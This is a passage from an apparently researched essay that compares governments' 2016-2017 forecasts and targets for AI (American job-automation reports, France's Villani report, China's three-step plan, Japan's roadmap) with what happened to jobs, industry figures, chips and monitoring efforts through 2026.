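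In the French report, Villani relied on the Employment Advisory Council, a body attached to the prime minister, which put about 10 percent of French jobs at high risk of automation. Cleaners held about 320,000 of these jobs, or 21 percent, by far the largest share. Drivers held only 3 percent, although the American officials had put them ahead of housecleaners.

The two governments disagreed because they used different criteria. The French council asked whether a job was repetitive, followed strict instructions, and involved little problem-solving or contact with the public. Many cleaning jobs fit that description. The Americans asked whether a machine could do the physical work. That was the better question, because a job can be monotonous for a person and still far too hard for a robot. Household robots still needed human operators in December 2026.

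### Writing, programming and pictures

All three documents hardly mentioned the work that language models and image generators later did best as something AI might take over. The Executive Office of the President mentioned "basic writing" and music composition once, in a box about a possible "end of work" that it called speculative. The State Council listed automated software development among the platforms to build and included "smart customer service" in its plans for finance. In France, Villani hoped that automation would free people to develop "uniquely human" skills such as creativity and abstract thinking, but also warned that the line between creative people and uncreative machines was becoming less clear and that no occupation could assume it was safe.

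Frey and Osborne predicted the automation of programming more accurately in their text than in their estimates. They suggested that programs might eventually learn from large collections of code how to write software to a person's specification, and that the work of software engineers "may soon largely be computerisable". This is a good description of the coding models that appeared eight years later. Yet they gave application developers only a 4.2 percent probability of automation, because the nine scores behind the estimate treated originality as a barrier to automation and could not account for a database of code.

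They thought a computer could produce something new fairly easily, but they doubted it could be creative, mainly because human values were hard to state clearly enough to put in a program. They likewise thought a machine could not hold a natural conversation until somebody supplied the common sense that people find hard to put into words.

Engineers got round both problems without defining what makes a paragraph good or a reply sensible. A language model learns much of this from its training text and from people's judgements of its answers. People can choose the better of two poems without being able to explain why, and many thousands of such choices are enough to train on. No equally large record of dexterous movement exists for machines to learn from, so dexterity remained a bottleneck for much longer.

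### What AI could do by December 2026

The next table compares Frey and Osborne's ratings with what AI systems can now do.

| Occupation | Probability of automation, 2013 | AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping clerks | 98% | Handles much of the routine paperwork |
| Customer service representatives | 55% | Answers many ordinary enquiries |
| Computer programmers | 48% | Often completes software jobs that take a skilled person a day or more |
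| Interpreters and translators | 38% | Translates fluently between major languages |
| Graphic designers | 8.2% | Makes finished pictures from a written description |
| Mathematicians | 4.7% | Proves theorems that experts had sought for decades |
| Writers and authors | 3.8% | Drafts articles, reports and stories on request |

Mathematicians are the most embarrassing case for Frey and Osborne, who used them to illustrate the creative intelligence that would keep a job safe. In their defence, the probabilities are for automating every task in an occupation, and their "decade or two" runs until 2033. A novelist also needs something to write about, and a designer has to find out what a client really wants. The table is therefore stronger evidence against the theory of bottlenecks than against any single probability.

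In March 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, studied which jobs were most exposed to language models. They called a task "exposed" if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time it took without making the result worse. They estimated that about 80 percent of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19 percent had at least half. Exposure was generally higher in better-paid jobs, the opposite of the pattern in the White House's chart.

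Clerical jobs are near the top of both the old and new lists. Singulariki's *Accounting and Bookkeeping Clerks*, an unofficial compilation of scores published by the International Labour Organization in 2025, puts the occupation's exposure to generative AI at 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, higher than about 99 percent of occupations. Writers, programmers and analysts have also moved up near the top, while cooks, cleaners and warehouse workers have moved down.

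Officials were partly right about when driving would be automated relative to other work. The Council of Economic Advisers estimated that self-driving vehicles threatened or would substantially change 2.2 to 3.1 million of about 3.7 million American driving jobs, including at least 80 percent of those in heavy trucks but only 30 to 40 percent of those in school buses, where the driver also looks after children. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, so officials were right to put drivers ahead of housecleaners. But machines could write a competent essay well before they could replace most drivers. The number of heavy-truck drivers rose from about 1.7 million in 2015 to about 2 million in 2023, which is consistent with the council's warning that widespread adoption might take decades.

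### What people use it for

An exposed task is one that AI could speed up, though people may still do it the old way because of habit, cost, regulation or worry about mistakes. In February 2025 Anthropic published an analysis of millions of conversations with its Claude models. About 37 percent of the work-related conversations concerned computing and mathematics, although only about 3 percent of Americans work in those fields. Writing and editing came next, and physical work hardly appeared. People worked with the model in 57 percent of cases, for example to learn from it or improve a draft, and handed the task over in the other 43 percent.

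Claude was especially popular with programmers, so these shares are not typical of all AI use. They still show that the work officials had thought safest was among the first to change, and that people in 2025 more often collaborated with AI than used it to replace human work.

A large gap between capability and use remained a year later. In March 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, reported that language models could in theory speed up 94 percent of the tasks in computing and mathematical jobs, while people were using Claude at work for 33 percent. The use of other companies' models presumably explains some of the gap, but probably not most of it.

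### What has happened to jobs

The evidence on jobs is harder to interpret, because interest rates, trade and the pandemic's aftermath also affected hiring after 2022. The clearest sign of change is among young workers. In August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University published a study of payroll records covering millions of American workers. The study found that since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed ones. Employment of software developers in that age group had fallen by nearly 20 percent from its peak. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady and often grew.

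Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether the gap between workers more and less exposed to AI arose because technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and then cut back when borrowing became expensive. They compared the two groups within the same firms and repeated the analysis without technology companies, and the gap remained. It was concentrated in jobs where people used AI to replace tasks, and did not appear where they used it mainly as an aid. AI is therefore a likely cause, but the evidence doesn't rule out every other explanation, such as a change in how firms train beginners.

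Freelancers were also affected early. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou found that, in the months after ChatGPT's release, freelance writers and editors on the website Upwork got about 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned about 5 percent less. The declines were somewhat larger for freelancers selling design and illustration after image generators appeared. These declines are small, but freelancers have no employer to keep paying them when demand drops, so their losses may have been an early sign of wider effects.

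Call centres fit the old forecast better. In *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, Revelio Labs (October 2026) reported that employment was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. The fall started in rich countries and coincided with the spread of chatbots. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of the workers who moved on found other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. That is close to what Furman feared. Employment still grew in the Philippines, where the industry association counted about 60,000 extra workers in 2025, according to *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (The Straits Times, November 2026).

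Frey and Osborne also drew an odd distinction between computer programmers and application developers that may have been right. They gave programmers, who mostly turn other people's specifications into code, a 48 percent chance of being automated, more than ten times the figure for developers, who also design the software. The Washington Post reported in March 2025 that American employment of programmers had fallen by more than a quarter in two years, while employment of developers had hardly changed, although some employers may merely have changed their programmers' job titles.

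Studies of whole labour markets have found much less. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. Most employers encouraged workers to use chatbots, and users saved about 3 percent of their working time. But Humlum and Vestergaard found no measurable effect on earnings or hours up to 2024, and could rule out an average effect of more than about 2 percent. In October 2025 researchers at Yale University's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution found no discernible disruption in the mix of American occupations 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Massenkoff and McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers, although they saw tentative signs that firms were hiring fewer young people for those jobs.

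These results are compatible with the Stanford study. People aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce, so a 13 percent fall among them would barely show in a national average. A firm that stops recruiting also doesn't put its existing employees out of work. The Danish study ended before companies began using agents widely, so it is weak evidence about 2026.

The forecast was therefore wrong about what AI would be able to do and who would use it first, but it may still prove right about who loses most. Most well-paid people in exposed jobs have kept their jobs, while some call-centre workers have moved to worse ones. The main exception so far is the young developers who could not find work, since they tend to have the degrees that were supposed to protect them.

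### The advice that followed

The Executive Office of the President based its near-term forecast on the late twentieth century, when computers had favoured the highly educated. Its historical chapter described a different outcome in the nineteenth century, when factories replaced skilled artisans with machines and less-skilled workers, reducing both inequality and the value of the artisans' skills.

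Some evidence suggests that language models can work in the older way. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support agents, some of whom had an AI assistant that suggested replies. The assistant raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by 14 percent on average, and by about a third among the least experienced, but did little for the best agents. It in effect passed on the habits of good agents to new ones. Whether beginners benefit depends on how employers respond, because a tool that makes a novice nearly as good as an expert also lets a firm manage with fewer novices.

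Much of the advice to workers depended on which jobs were expected to be automated first. Frey and Osborne concluded that people would have to acquire creative and social skills to stay ahead of machines, and Villani wanted schools to teach creativity for much the same reason. The State Council planned to retrain people whose work was simple and repetitive. Social skills may still protect workers in jobs that require physical presence, such as nursing. But a student who began a computing degree in 2021 because programming looked safe would have graduated in 2025, when young developers were finding it harder to get a first job.

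The American officials had partly allowed for being wrong. The Executive Office of the President thought specific predictions were impossible, and argued that policy had to cover the whole economy because the areas of greatest impact would be hard to foresee. Stronger unemployment insurance helps a translator as much as a truck driver. So does wage insurance, which replaces part of the lost income when someone has to take a lower-paid job, though the officials had suggested it with drivers in mind. Neither does much for a graduate who has never been hired, because both pay only people who have lost a job.

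## Dated targets in the Chinese and Japanese plans

The American forecasts about jobs gave vague time frames such as "a decade or two", while the Chinese and Japanese governments gave dates for the development of AI itself, in steps that ran to about 2030. China's State Council attached sums of money to its steps, and a ministry added error rates and chip speeds, so people can check many of these targets. But a government could meet most of them and still have misjudged how AI would develop.

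### China's three steps

DigiChina's translation of the July 2017 plan gives these goals:

| By | Technology | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with globally advanced levels | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies and applications world-leading | Over 400 billion | Over 5 trillion |
| 2030 | World-leading theory, technology and applications; the world's primary AI innovation centre | Over 1 trillion | Over 10 trillion |

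Most of the technology goals are relative to other countries. Chinese laboratories could be "in step" in 2020 whether AI had advanced enormously or hardly at all, so the goal shows what officials thought about China's ability to catch up but very little about what they expected AI to do. The schedule, in which China draws level in three years and leads in some fields five years later, does assume that the leading countries advance steadily and that none suddenly pulls away.

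The money targets also imply steady progress. Going from 150 to 400 billion yuan in five years requires growth of about 22 percent a year, and going from 400 billion to 1 trillion in the next five requires about 20 percent. Many young industries grow that fast. Officials who expected AI to transform the economy before 2030 would probably have set targets that required faster growth in the later years, though they may just have preferred round numbers.

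The State Council set a goal of leading in "some" technologies by 2025, but in the same document it described China as already leading the world in speech and image recognition. By that description, China had already met the goal in 2017, unless the goal referred to additional fields.

### Product targets for 2020

In December 2017 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology followed up with an action plan for 2018 to 2020, available in English in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018). Its targets are far more concrete, including a drone camera mount accurate to 0.005 degrees and a 20 percent cut in the operating costs of digital workshops.

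| Product | Target for 2020 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese speech recognition | 96% average accuracy; 92% from five metres away | First part probably met |
| Face recognition in complex, moving scenes | Detects over 97% of faces, identifies over 90% correctly | Plausible, but no public test settles it |
| Chinese–English translation | Over 85% accuracy | Impossible to score, because the ministry named no measure |
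| Medical imaging for common diseases of six body parts | Detects over 95%, with under 1% false negatives and under 5% false positives | Not shown across the whole range |
| Chips for training neural networks | 128 trillion operations a second; over 1 trillion per watt | Speed met in 2019, efficiency narrowly missed |

The ministry's medical target combines a 95 percent detection rate with a false-negative rate below 1 percent. In ordinary usage these are incompatible, because a system that detects 95 percent of diseases has a false-negative rate of 5 percent. They are compatible only if the ministry meant that fewer than 1 in 100 patients given the all-clear would turn out to be ill.

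All of these targets assume that existing kinds of product would improve somewhat, and some assume very little improvement. China Electronics News (2019), a trade newspaper, reported speech-recognition accuracy above 97 percent at Baidu, iFlytek and Sogou. But all three companies had announced 97 percent in November 2016, a year before the ministry set its target of 96 percent. The ministry may have meant accuracy in noisier conditions, in which case the companies' figures don't show that anyone met the target. Otherwise, the industry had already reached the target when the ministry set it.

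The chip target has the opposite problem. Nvidia's best chip of 2017 performed 125 trillion operations a second, so the ministry was asking Chinese companies to match it by 2020. Huawei's Ascend 910 reached twice the required speed in August 2019, at about 0.8 trillion operations a second per watt. In May 2020 Nvidia announced a chip that performed 312 trillion operations a second, more than twice the speed the target required.

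The ministry also listed the neural networks that chips might support: convolutional networks, used mostly for images, and two types that process a sequence one element at a time. It did not mention the Transformer, which Google had published six months earlier and which soon replaced the two sequential types in most language work.

Meeting a target is also weak evidence of foresight because a ministry can fund the result it has announced. In 2018 the ministry invited companies to apply for government support to develop the listed technologies, in a scheme that the research centre CSET translated as *Work Plan Unveiling the Key Tasks for Innovation*. Meeting a target with such support shows that it was feasible with help, but not that officials understood what would matter.

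### Counting the industry

The target for the first step looked almost out of reach a year before it was due. Xinhua's *Scale of China's core AI industry hit 51b yuan in 2019* (2020) reported a vice-minister's announcement that the core industry was worth only 51 billion yuan at the end of 2019. Two months later, China Daily's *China at the forefront of AI adoption* (2020) gave another vice-minister's figure of 77 billion for the first half of 2020. Doubling that gives 154 billion for the year, just enough to meet the target.

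Xinhua (2021) reported that a research academy under the same ministry estimated the AI industry at 303.1 billion yuan in 2020, up 15.1 percent from 2019. That growth rate implies a 2019 figure of about 263 billion, five times the vice-minister's, so the academy was evidently counting a much larger industry. China passed the 2020 target on either count, narrowly on the smaller one and by a factor of two on the academy's.

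China's core AI industry reached its 2025 target early. In June 2022 the minister said that it had passed 400 billion yuan, according to Global Times' *Value of China's core AI industry surpasses 400 bln yuan* (2022). A later minister announced that it was worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan by 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). That figure also exceeds the 2030 target.

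Other official figures are hard to reconcile. The academy put the core industry at over 900 billion yuan in 2024, according to the Hangzhou municipal government's *China's core AI industry poised to surpass 1 tln yuan this year* (2025). But the Beijing municipal government's *Beijing Developed into “Top AI City”* (2025) puts the capital's share at nearly 350 billion, or half of the national total, which implies about 700 billion nationally. A second institute affiliated with the ministry put the "AI core sector" at 4.77 trillion yuan in 2025, as Ma reported in *China's AI core industry to hit 12.6t yuan by 2030* (2026). That is four times the minister's figure for the same year.

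Even the number of companies is uncertain. The ministry counted over 2,600 at the end of 2019, but in September 2025 its data showed growth from just over 1,400 to more than 5,000 in five years, according to Xinhua (2025).

These gaps are possible because there is no agreed definition of AI, let alone of its core industry. Zhu, Geng and He (2026), one of whom works at the research institute of China's statistics bureau, proposed a way to measure the industry in *Reflections and Practices on Statistical Monitoring of the Artificial Intelligence Industry*. The four layers of their "core" are computing power, data services, algorithms and intelligent devices. They count every company in an industry that belongs to the core, and they suggest including chip manufacturing, so a factory that makes chips for washing machines could count in full. They discuss online music, films and games under data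 services. For companies in other industries, they search business descriptions for 110 keywords, including "database", "cloud computing" and "computer programming", and ask government departments to confirm the matches.

This is one proposal, tried in one region, and the ministry may count differently, but it shows how a total can multiply without anyone making up figures. Officials also changed the industry's categories several times. A Chinese standards institute divided the AI industry into three layers in 2021, and the ministry used four in 2024, with a separate layer for large models.

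China probably still met the 2025 target. It would have missed it only if two thirds of the minister's 1.2 trillion yuan fell outside what the State Council meant in 2017. How far China exceeded the target is unclear. According to Global Times, the institute behind the 4.77 trillion figure expected in early 2023 that the core industry would reach only 600 billion yuan in 2026. Either the industry grew much faster than specialists expected or the definition widened, and probably both happened after ChatGPT.

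The date of the 400 billion announcement matters more than the margin. An official who tracked progress by industry size would have concluded in the summer of 2022 that China was three years ahead of schedule. Five months after the announcement, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which Chinese companies could not match at the time.

### Chinese models and the frontier

The technical goal for 2020 was met in some fields. Tsinghua University's *人工智能发展报告 2020* (2020), a report on ten years of AI research, ranked China's research output just behind America's in more than ten areas, including language processing and machine learning, but found it was still catching up in robotics and computing theory. The ranking is based on papers, so it doesn't measure how well Chinese systems performed. Chinese companies were level with American ones in face and speech recognition but about a year behind in large language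 models. OpenAI presented GPT-3 in May 2020, and Huawei announced PanGu-α, a Chinese model of similar size, in April 2021.

The best evidence for 2025 is DeepSeek. Its reasoning model R1 came out in January, four months after OpenAI's o1-preview. R1 briefly matched the best American system in February, according to an account of Stanford University's AI Index in Business Today (2026). In December 2025 DeepSeek released V3.2, which it described as comparable to OpenAI's GPT-5, a model then four months old. A special version of V3.2 reached the gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. DeepSeek also admitted that V3.2 had less general knowledge than the leading closed models because it had used less computing power in training.

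Measurements of the gap since then seem to contradict each other. According to Business Today, the Stanford researchers wrote that the gap had "effectively closed" and that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025, with an American model 2.7 percent ahead in March 2026. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months and always by at least four.

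Both can be right, because they measure different things. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks and converts the difference into time. The Stanford figure probably comes from a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, as it did in the previous edition. Leading models there have ratings of around 1,500, so 2.7 percent is about 40 points. The standard formula for such ratings turns that into the chance that a voter prefers the leader:

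P = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−40/400</sup>) ≈ 0.56

A lead that users notice 56 percent of the time can easily take seven months to close, especially if the harder benchmarks include tasks that ordinary users never try.

By late 2026 a small gap remained. Willison reported that in the autumn Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on an index compiled by the company Artificial Analysis, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of the OpenAI and Google models in the comparison, at 53. Earlier in the year, Epoch AI had found that the best downloadable models were an average of four months behind the best closed ones. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the lag could be as long as nine months. None of these comparisons includes unreleased models.

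Whether China leads the world in AI depends on how "world-leading" is defined. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) offers several possible measures, and Gul's *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (2026) suggests another.

| What "world-leading" might mean | Who leads in 2026 |
|---|---|
| The most capable released model | United States, by a few months |
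| The most capable model that anyone can download | China |
| AI patents | China, with 69.7% of filings worldwide |
| Industrial robots installed | China, at nine times the American rate |
| Private investment in AI | United States, $285.9bn to $12.4bn |
| Number of strong developers | China, with dozens, against three American "frontier champions" |

On most of these readings, China reached the 2025 goal of leading in some technologies. Its claim to "major breakthroughs" in theory is weaker, since R1 was an important practical result rather than a theoretical one. The State Council also wanted AI to be the main force behind industrial upgrading by 2025. According to Xinhua, just over 30 percent of manufacturers above a modest size used AI at all by the end of that year, so China probably missed that goal.

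China's goal of becoming the world's primary AI "innovation centre" by 2030 isn't due yet. China already has a fair claim to being an innovation centre if that means a place with many good laboratories that publish their models. It is harder to call China the primary one when its best models arrive a few months after another country's.

### Chips and the American lead in language models

The State Council listed high-end chips among the things China lacked, and the ministry's action plan called for developing them. But the State Council planned to draw on research and talent from around the world, and it did not discuss what would happen if another government cut off the supply.

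That began to happen in 2019, when the United States restricted sales of American technology to Huawei and then to several Chinese AI companies, including iFlytek and SenseTime. In 2020 it stopped Huawei from using the Taiwanese manufacturer that made the Ascend 910, the chip that had met the ministry's speed target. In October 2022 it restricted exports to China as a whole of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. American governments have since tightened some of these rules and relaxed others.

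Chinese observers were slow to see how far American pressure would go. In an outlook for 2020, China Electronics News (2020) expected the pressure to shift from components to companies that apply AI in particular industries, but the controls of 2022 shifted it towards components instead.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed with slower connections to satisfy the 2022 export controls. DeepSeek had to write unusually efficient software to compensate. Its success can look like proof that the controls failed. Ma reported that Wang Yiming, a former official at a State Council research centre, argued that American containment had spurred China to new breakthroughs.

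This is partly true, but efficient software would have achieved more with more chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes many Chinese developers as "compute-poor". In 2025 Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. An official call for projects, *2025年人工智能产业及赋能新型工业化创新任务揭榜挂帅申报指南* (2025), also suggests that the shortage persisted. It asks for a Chinese training chip with at least 90 percent of the performance of advanced foreign ones by 2027, ten years after the State Council recorded the gap.

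The controls explain part of the American lead, but not how it began. Chinese companies could still buy Nvidia's best chips when OpenAI built GPT-3. Few of them wanted to spend as much as OpenAI did on a text predictor, and Chinese experts gave them little reason to. Tsinghua University's list of key areas for the 2020s, published eight months after GPT-3, included brain-like hardware and digital ethics, with language processing last, according to Xinhua. The State Council's target dates allowed for slow Chinese progress, but not for a sudden American advance in a field that neither government had made its top priority.

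### Whether the plan deserves the credit

Creemers warned in 2017 against dismissing the document, because officials had spent political capital on it and considerable resources would follow. Those resources did follow. CSET records that the number of AI industry alliances, through which the state coordinates companies, universities and local governments, doubled after 2017 to 190 in 2019. The government also opened 11 pilot zones for AI and launched a 60-billion-yuan investment fund.

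Education is probably the best argument for the plan. The State Council asked for AI degrees, and in March 2019 the education ministry approved the first large group of them, at 35 universities. DeepSeek hires many recent graduates, and researchers at Stanford's Hoover Institution found in 2025 that more than half of the roughly 200 people behind DeepSeek's papers had studied and worked only in China. But most of them must have chosen their subject before the new degrees existed. Ambitious students also had reasons to study machine learning without the State Council's encouragement.

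One argument against crediting the plan is that Chinese technology giants had put a great deal of money into AI "well before the government set targets", as New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) points out. The government then singled out companies for work other than language models. MacroPolo's *The Plan* lists Baidu for self-driving cars, Alibaba for smart cities, Tencent for medical imaging and iFlytek for speech. Alibaba's most influential contribution has been Qwen, a family of open language models. DeepSeek was founded in 2023 and was little known before early 2025, when its success wiped $1 trillion off American technology stocks, according to Gul. The investment fund was set up in the same month that DeepSeek released R1, so it can't have paid for the model.

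Public research money was also going to other approaches. *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2020年度第一批项目申报指南建议* (2020), a request for proposals under the plan's flagship project, called for neural networks modelled on brain circuits, with at least a million artificial neurons and a tenfold cut in the labelled examples they needed. GPT-3 achieved a larger cut that same year with a method the request did not mention.

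The plan very likely did not cause the successes that now make it look prescient. It may have made some success more likely, because local officials and investors could take it as a sign that AI was safe to support. That effect is hard to separate from the worldwide boom, which would have reached China anyway, given its engineers and internet companies. Triolo and Webster already suspected in 2017 that a government plan might not be the deciding factor.

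### Japan's three phases

Japan's roadmap is a few months older than China's plan. The Strategic Council for AI Technology, which Prime Minister Shinzo Abe had set up in 2016, published it in March 2017. It divided the spread of AI into three phases:

- Until about 2020, companies use data-driven AI separately within each field.
- From then until some time between 2025 and 2030, the public uses AI and data across fields.
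- After that, the fields connect and multiply into a single "ecosystem".

The council applied the phases to three priorities: productivity, health and welfare, and mobility.

The council's phases have aged surprisingly well as a description of how AI would broaden. Separate systems for separate jobs were normal until about 2020, ordinary people began to use general chatbots in 2022, and by 2026 AI agents were working across many programs and services. But the council gave no measure for any phase, so its forecast would have been hard to prove wrong. An official could have declared that the second phase had arrived if factories had merely begun to share data with delivery companies.

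The council was also mistaken about what would connect the fields. It expected AI to work across fields once organisations joined up the data and services they had built in each one. But in 2020, when Japan's first phase was only ending, one model trained on general text could already attempt tasks from many fields without organisations having to link their data.

Japan lagged behind the second phase of its own plan. In a survey for the communications ministry's 2025 white paper, 26.7 percent of Japanese respondents had used generative AI, compared with 68.8 percent in the United States and 81.2 percent in China. Online surveys probably overstate use in China because they tend to reach city dwellers, but not by enough to explain a threefold difference. Progress in mobility was slower still. Japan's first public service with no driver responsible for the vehicle opened in May 2023 in Eiheiji,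 where small electric carts carry passengers along two kilometres of former railway line at up to 12 kilometres an hour.

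## How governments monitored progress and revised the strategies

Forecasts and target dates often turn out wrong, so it matters whether officials have a way to notice and change course. In the US October report, the National Science and Technology Council made three recommendations for this purpose:

- Recommendation 10: the council's own subcommittee on machine learning should monitor AI, report regularly to senior officials, especially on milestones, and revise the list of milestones as expert opinion changed.
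- Recommendation 11: the government should watch the state of AI in other countries.
- Recommendation 12: companies should keep the government informed of their general progress, including whether they were likely to reach milestones soon.

The National Science and Technology Council also suggested ways to monitor progress, such as repeated surveys of experts, prediction markets that reward people for being right, and analysis of trends in papers and patents. Academics and companies published most of their basic research in 2016, but the council warned that if competition made companies more secretive, monitoring could become harder and the public more worried.

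Officials could monitor AI progress without believing that general AI was near. Monitoring took little effort and would protect against an error in the council's forecast, but only if somebody continued it after the Obama administration left in January 2017.

### What became of the recommendations

Ed Felten, the subcommittee's co-chair, said in 2016 that it would monitor advances and milestones in government, companies and other countries, according to R&D World's *Artificial Intelligence Goes to Washington*. But its charter ran only until 31 July 2017, less than ten months after the recommendation. None of the charter's seven functions, as listed by Garris, mentions milestones. The closest was to report to federal officials on how agencies used AI and on developments in the private sector.

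The Trump administration kept a subcommittee with the same name but gave it different work. In June 2018 it became the "operations and implementation arm" of a new Select Committee on AI, according to Defense One's *Here's What the White House's AI Committee Will Focus On* (2018). The National Science and Technology Council gave the Select Committee a charter with five functions, none of which concerns what AI can do or might soon do. They cover research planning, priorities, partnerships, access to data and computers, and document clearance.

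Officials mostly tracked their own activities. At its second meeting, the Select Committee discussed how to track implementation of the research plan, according to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Update from the National Science and Technology Council Select Committee* (2018). From September 2019, agencies also reported their non-defence spending on AI research under the plan's headings, which the White House called a baseline for tracking priorities. A government needs such figures, but it could carry out every item in a research plan without noticing that a company had made the plan out of date.

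The White House's list of its main AI documents from 2017 to January 2021 includes no report on milestones. An unpublished one may exist, because the council had asked for reports to senior officials and had only suggested that the subcommittee consider informing the public. But the 2019 research plan describes the subcommittee's duties without mentioning milestones. The 2023 plan brought back the 2016 wording about watching for milestones, three years after GPT-3 had met the one on transfer learning.

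In January 2021 Congress went further than recommendation 10 by creating a National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC). The committee's 13 subjects include "progress toward artificial general intelligence", according to the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee*. Its first report was due within a year, but the committee started work only in May 2022 and reported a year later, 16 months late and half a year after ChatGPT's release. In their opening letter, the chair and vice chair told the president that the world had "changed dramatically" since the committee began (NAIAC, 2023).

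American officials followed recommendation 11 more willingly, since both parties worried about China, but they mainly tracked money, talent and companies. For example, Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018, and a January 2021 draft of its final report described China's investments, its recruitment abroad and six "national champion" companies, including Huawei and Baidu. A list of companies misses any founded later, such as DeepSeek, whereas a milestone like "a Chinese model matches the best American one at mathematics" would apply to them too.

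At first there was no mechanism for carrying out Recommendation 12. The White House invited the heads of industrial laboratories to a summit in May 2018, but a summit is poorly suited to disclosing unfinished products. NAIAC is also poorly suited to this because it has to hold most of its meetings in public. Its members included James Manyika of Google and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, according to NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024). In May 2023 the White House described a meeting at which AI companies instead received information, in a briefing on cyber threats from national security experts.

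By then the council's warning about secrecy had come true with the release of GPT-4. President Biden's order of October 2023 made the voluntary updates a legal duty for developers of the largest models, until President Trump revoked it. Part of that duty survives in California, where a law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This is closer to what the council wanted than anything in federal law, because it covers models the public has not seen.

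People outside government did much of the monitoring the council had imagined. Academics repeated the expert surveys, Stanford University published an annual index, and non-profits such as Epoch AI and METR measured trends in computing power and capability. Officials could have read this work for free to find out whether AI was moving faster than expected, but there was no rule about who had to read it or what they had to do next.

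### American revisions from 2019 to 2023

The US government asked the public to comment on its existing research plan before revising it in 2019 and 2023. For the 2019 plan, officials received nearly 50 responses, and the National Science and Technology Council noted that none called for removing any of the seven strategies. For the 2023 plan, they received over 60, many of which again endorsed the existing approach. People asked to comment on a plan tend to suggest additions, and each revision kept every old strategy and added one.

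The consultations were also badly timed, because both times the most important new evidence about language models arrived after officials had asked the public what should change. They asked for comments in September 2018, and BERT and GPT-2 appeared before they published the plan in June 2019. They asked again in February 2022, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared before they published the next plan in May 2023.

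The 2019 revision barely changed expectations of AI capability. It called general-purpose AI a "long-term goal" and defined it as systems with the flexibility and versatility of human intelligence across many cognitive domains.

NSCAI noticed GPT-3 within eight months. In *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, a chapter of its final report of March 2021, the commission cited the GPT-3 paper and admitted that few people would have predicted such progress in language five years earlier. But a footnote to the same chapter listed the limitations of current machine learning, including that systems solved only narrow tasks, could not generalise to related problems and needed large amounts of labelled data. GPT-3 was at least a partial counterexample to all three. The footnote still fairly described most AI in use at the time, but the commission missed what GPT-3 implied about the future. In the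 January draft, NSCAI had written that breakthroughs towards more general AI were "decades away and in no way guaranteed", much as the council had in 2016.

The commission's chair, former Google head Eric Schmidt, later founded the think tank SCSP to continue its work. In September 2023, SCSP's *Generative AI* called large language models a "step change" and a "fundamentally different" path for AI. The technology had improved a great deal since 2021, but the commission had already cited this path in its discussion of GPT-3.

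The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* described foundation models, large models that people can adapt to many uses, as a development towards general-purpose AI. It gave as examples GPT-4 and BERT, whose skills it said "might begin to resemble intelligence within certain domains". BERT was nearly five years old and needed fine-tuning for each task, so listing it with GPT-4 understated how much had changed.

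The 2016 and 2019 plans have separate headings for general-purpose AI, "scalable" AI (which then meant teams of cooperating systems) and human-like AI. In 2023 the council combined the first two as "scalable general-purpose AI systems" and dropped the heading for human-like AI. Officials had evidently accepted that generality might come from scale, although they gave the idea only one paragraph, mostly about problems such as false statements, bias and privacy.

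The 2023 plan also lists "existential risk" from general AI among long-term risks that are hard to quantify, but gives no date or sign that the risk was getting closer. The council judged the 2019 strategies still broadly valid. That was true partly because they were so general that almost no discovery could make "long-term investments in AI research" a bad idea.

The White House seems to have realised the plan was not enough. The same month, it asked for comments on a separate National AI Strategy that would pay "particular attention to recent and projected advances", according to *White House Releases New AI National Frameworks, Educator Recommendations* (2023). Biden signed the executive order that October, before any such strategy had appeared.

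### Britain's promise to watch

The UK government's *National AI Strategy* of September 2021 notes that researchers had been promising breakthroughs "about 20 years away" since the 1950s. In 2016 the American council had used the same history to support its forecast that they were still far off. The UK strategy treats it as a reason not to make specific predictions, and concludes that it is "critical to watch the evolution of the technology" and to take the possibility of general AI seriously.

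This is a better response to bad forecasts, because a government that admits it doesn't know the date has a reason to keep checking. Ministers also promised more precise and timely monitoring of AI progress. However, their first priority was the economic and social effects of existing systems, and the example they showcased was AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold was a major scientific advance, but it was a specialised system.

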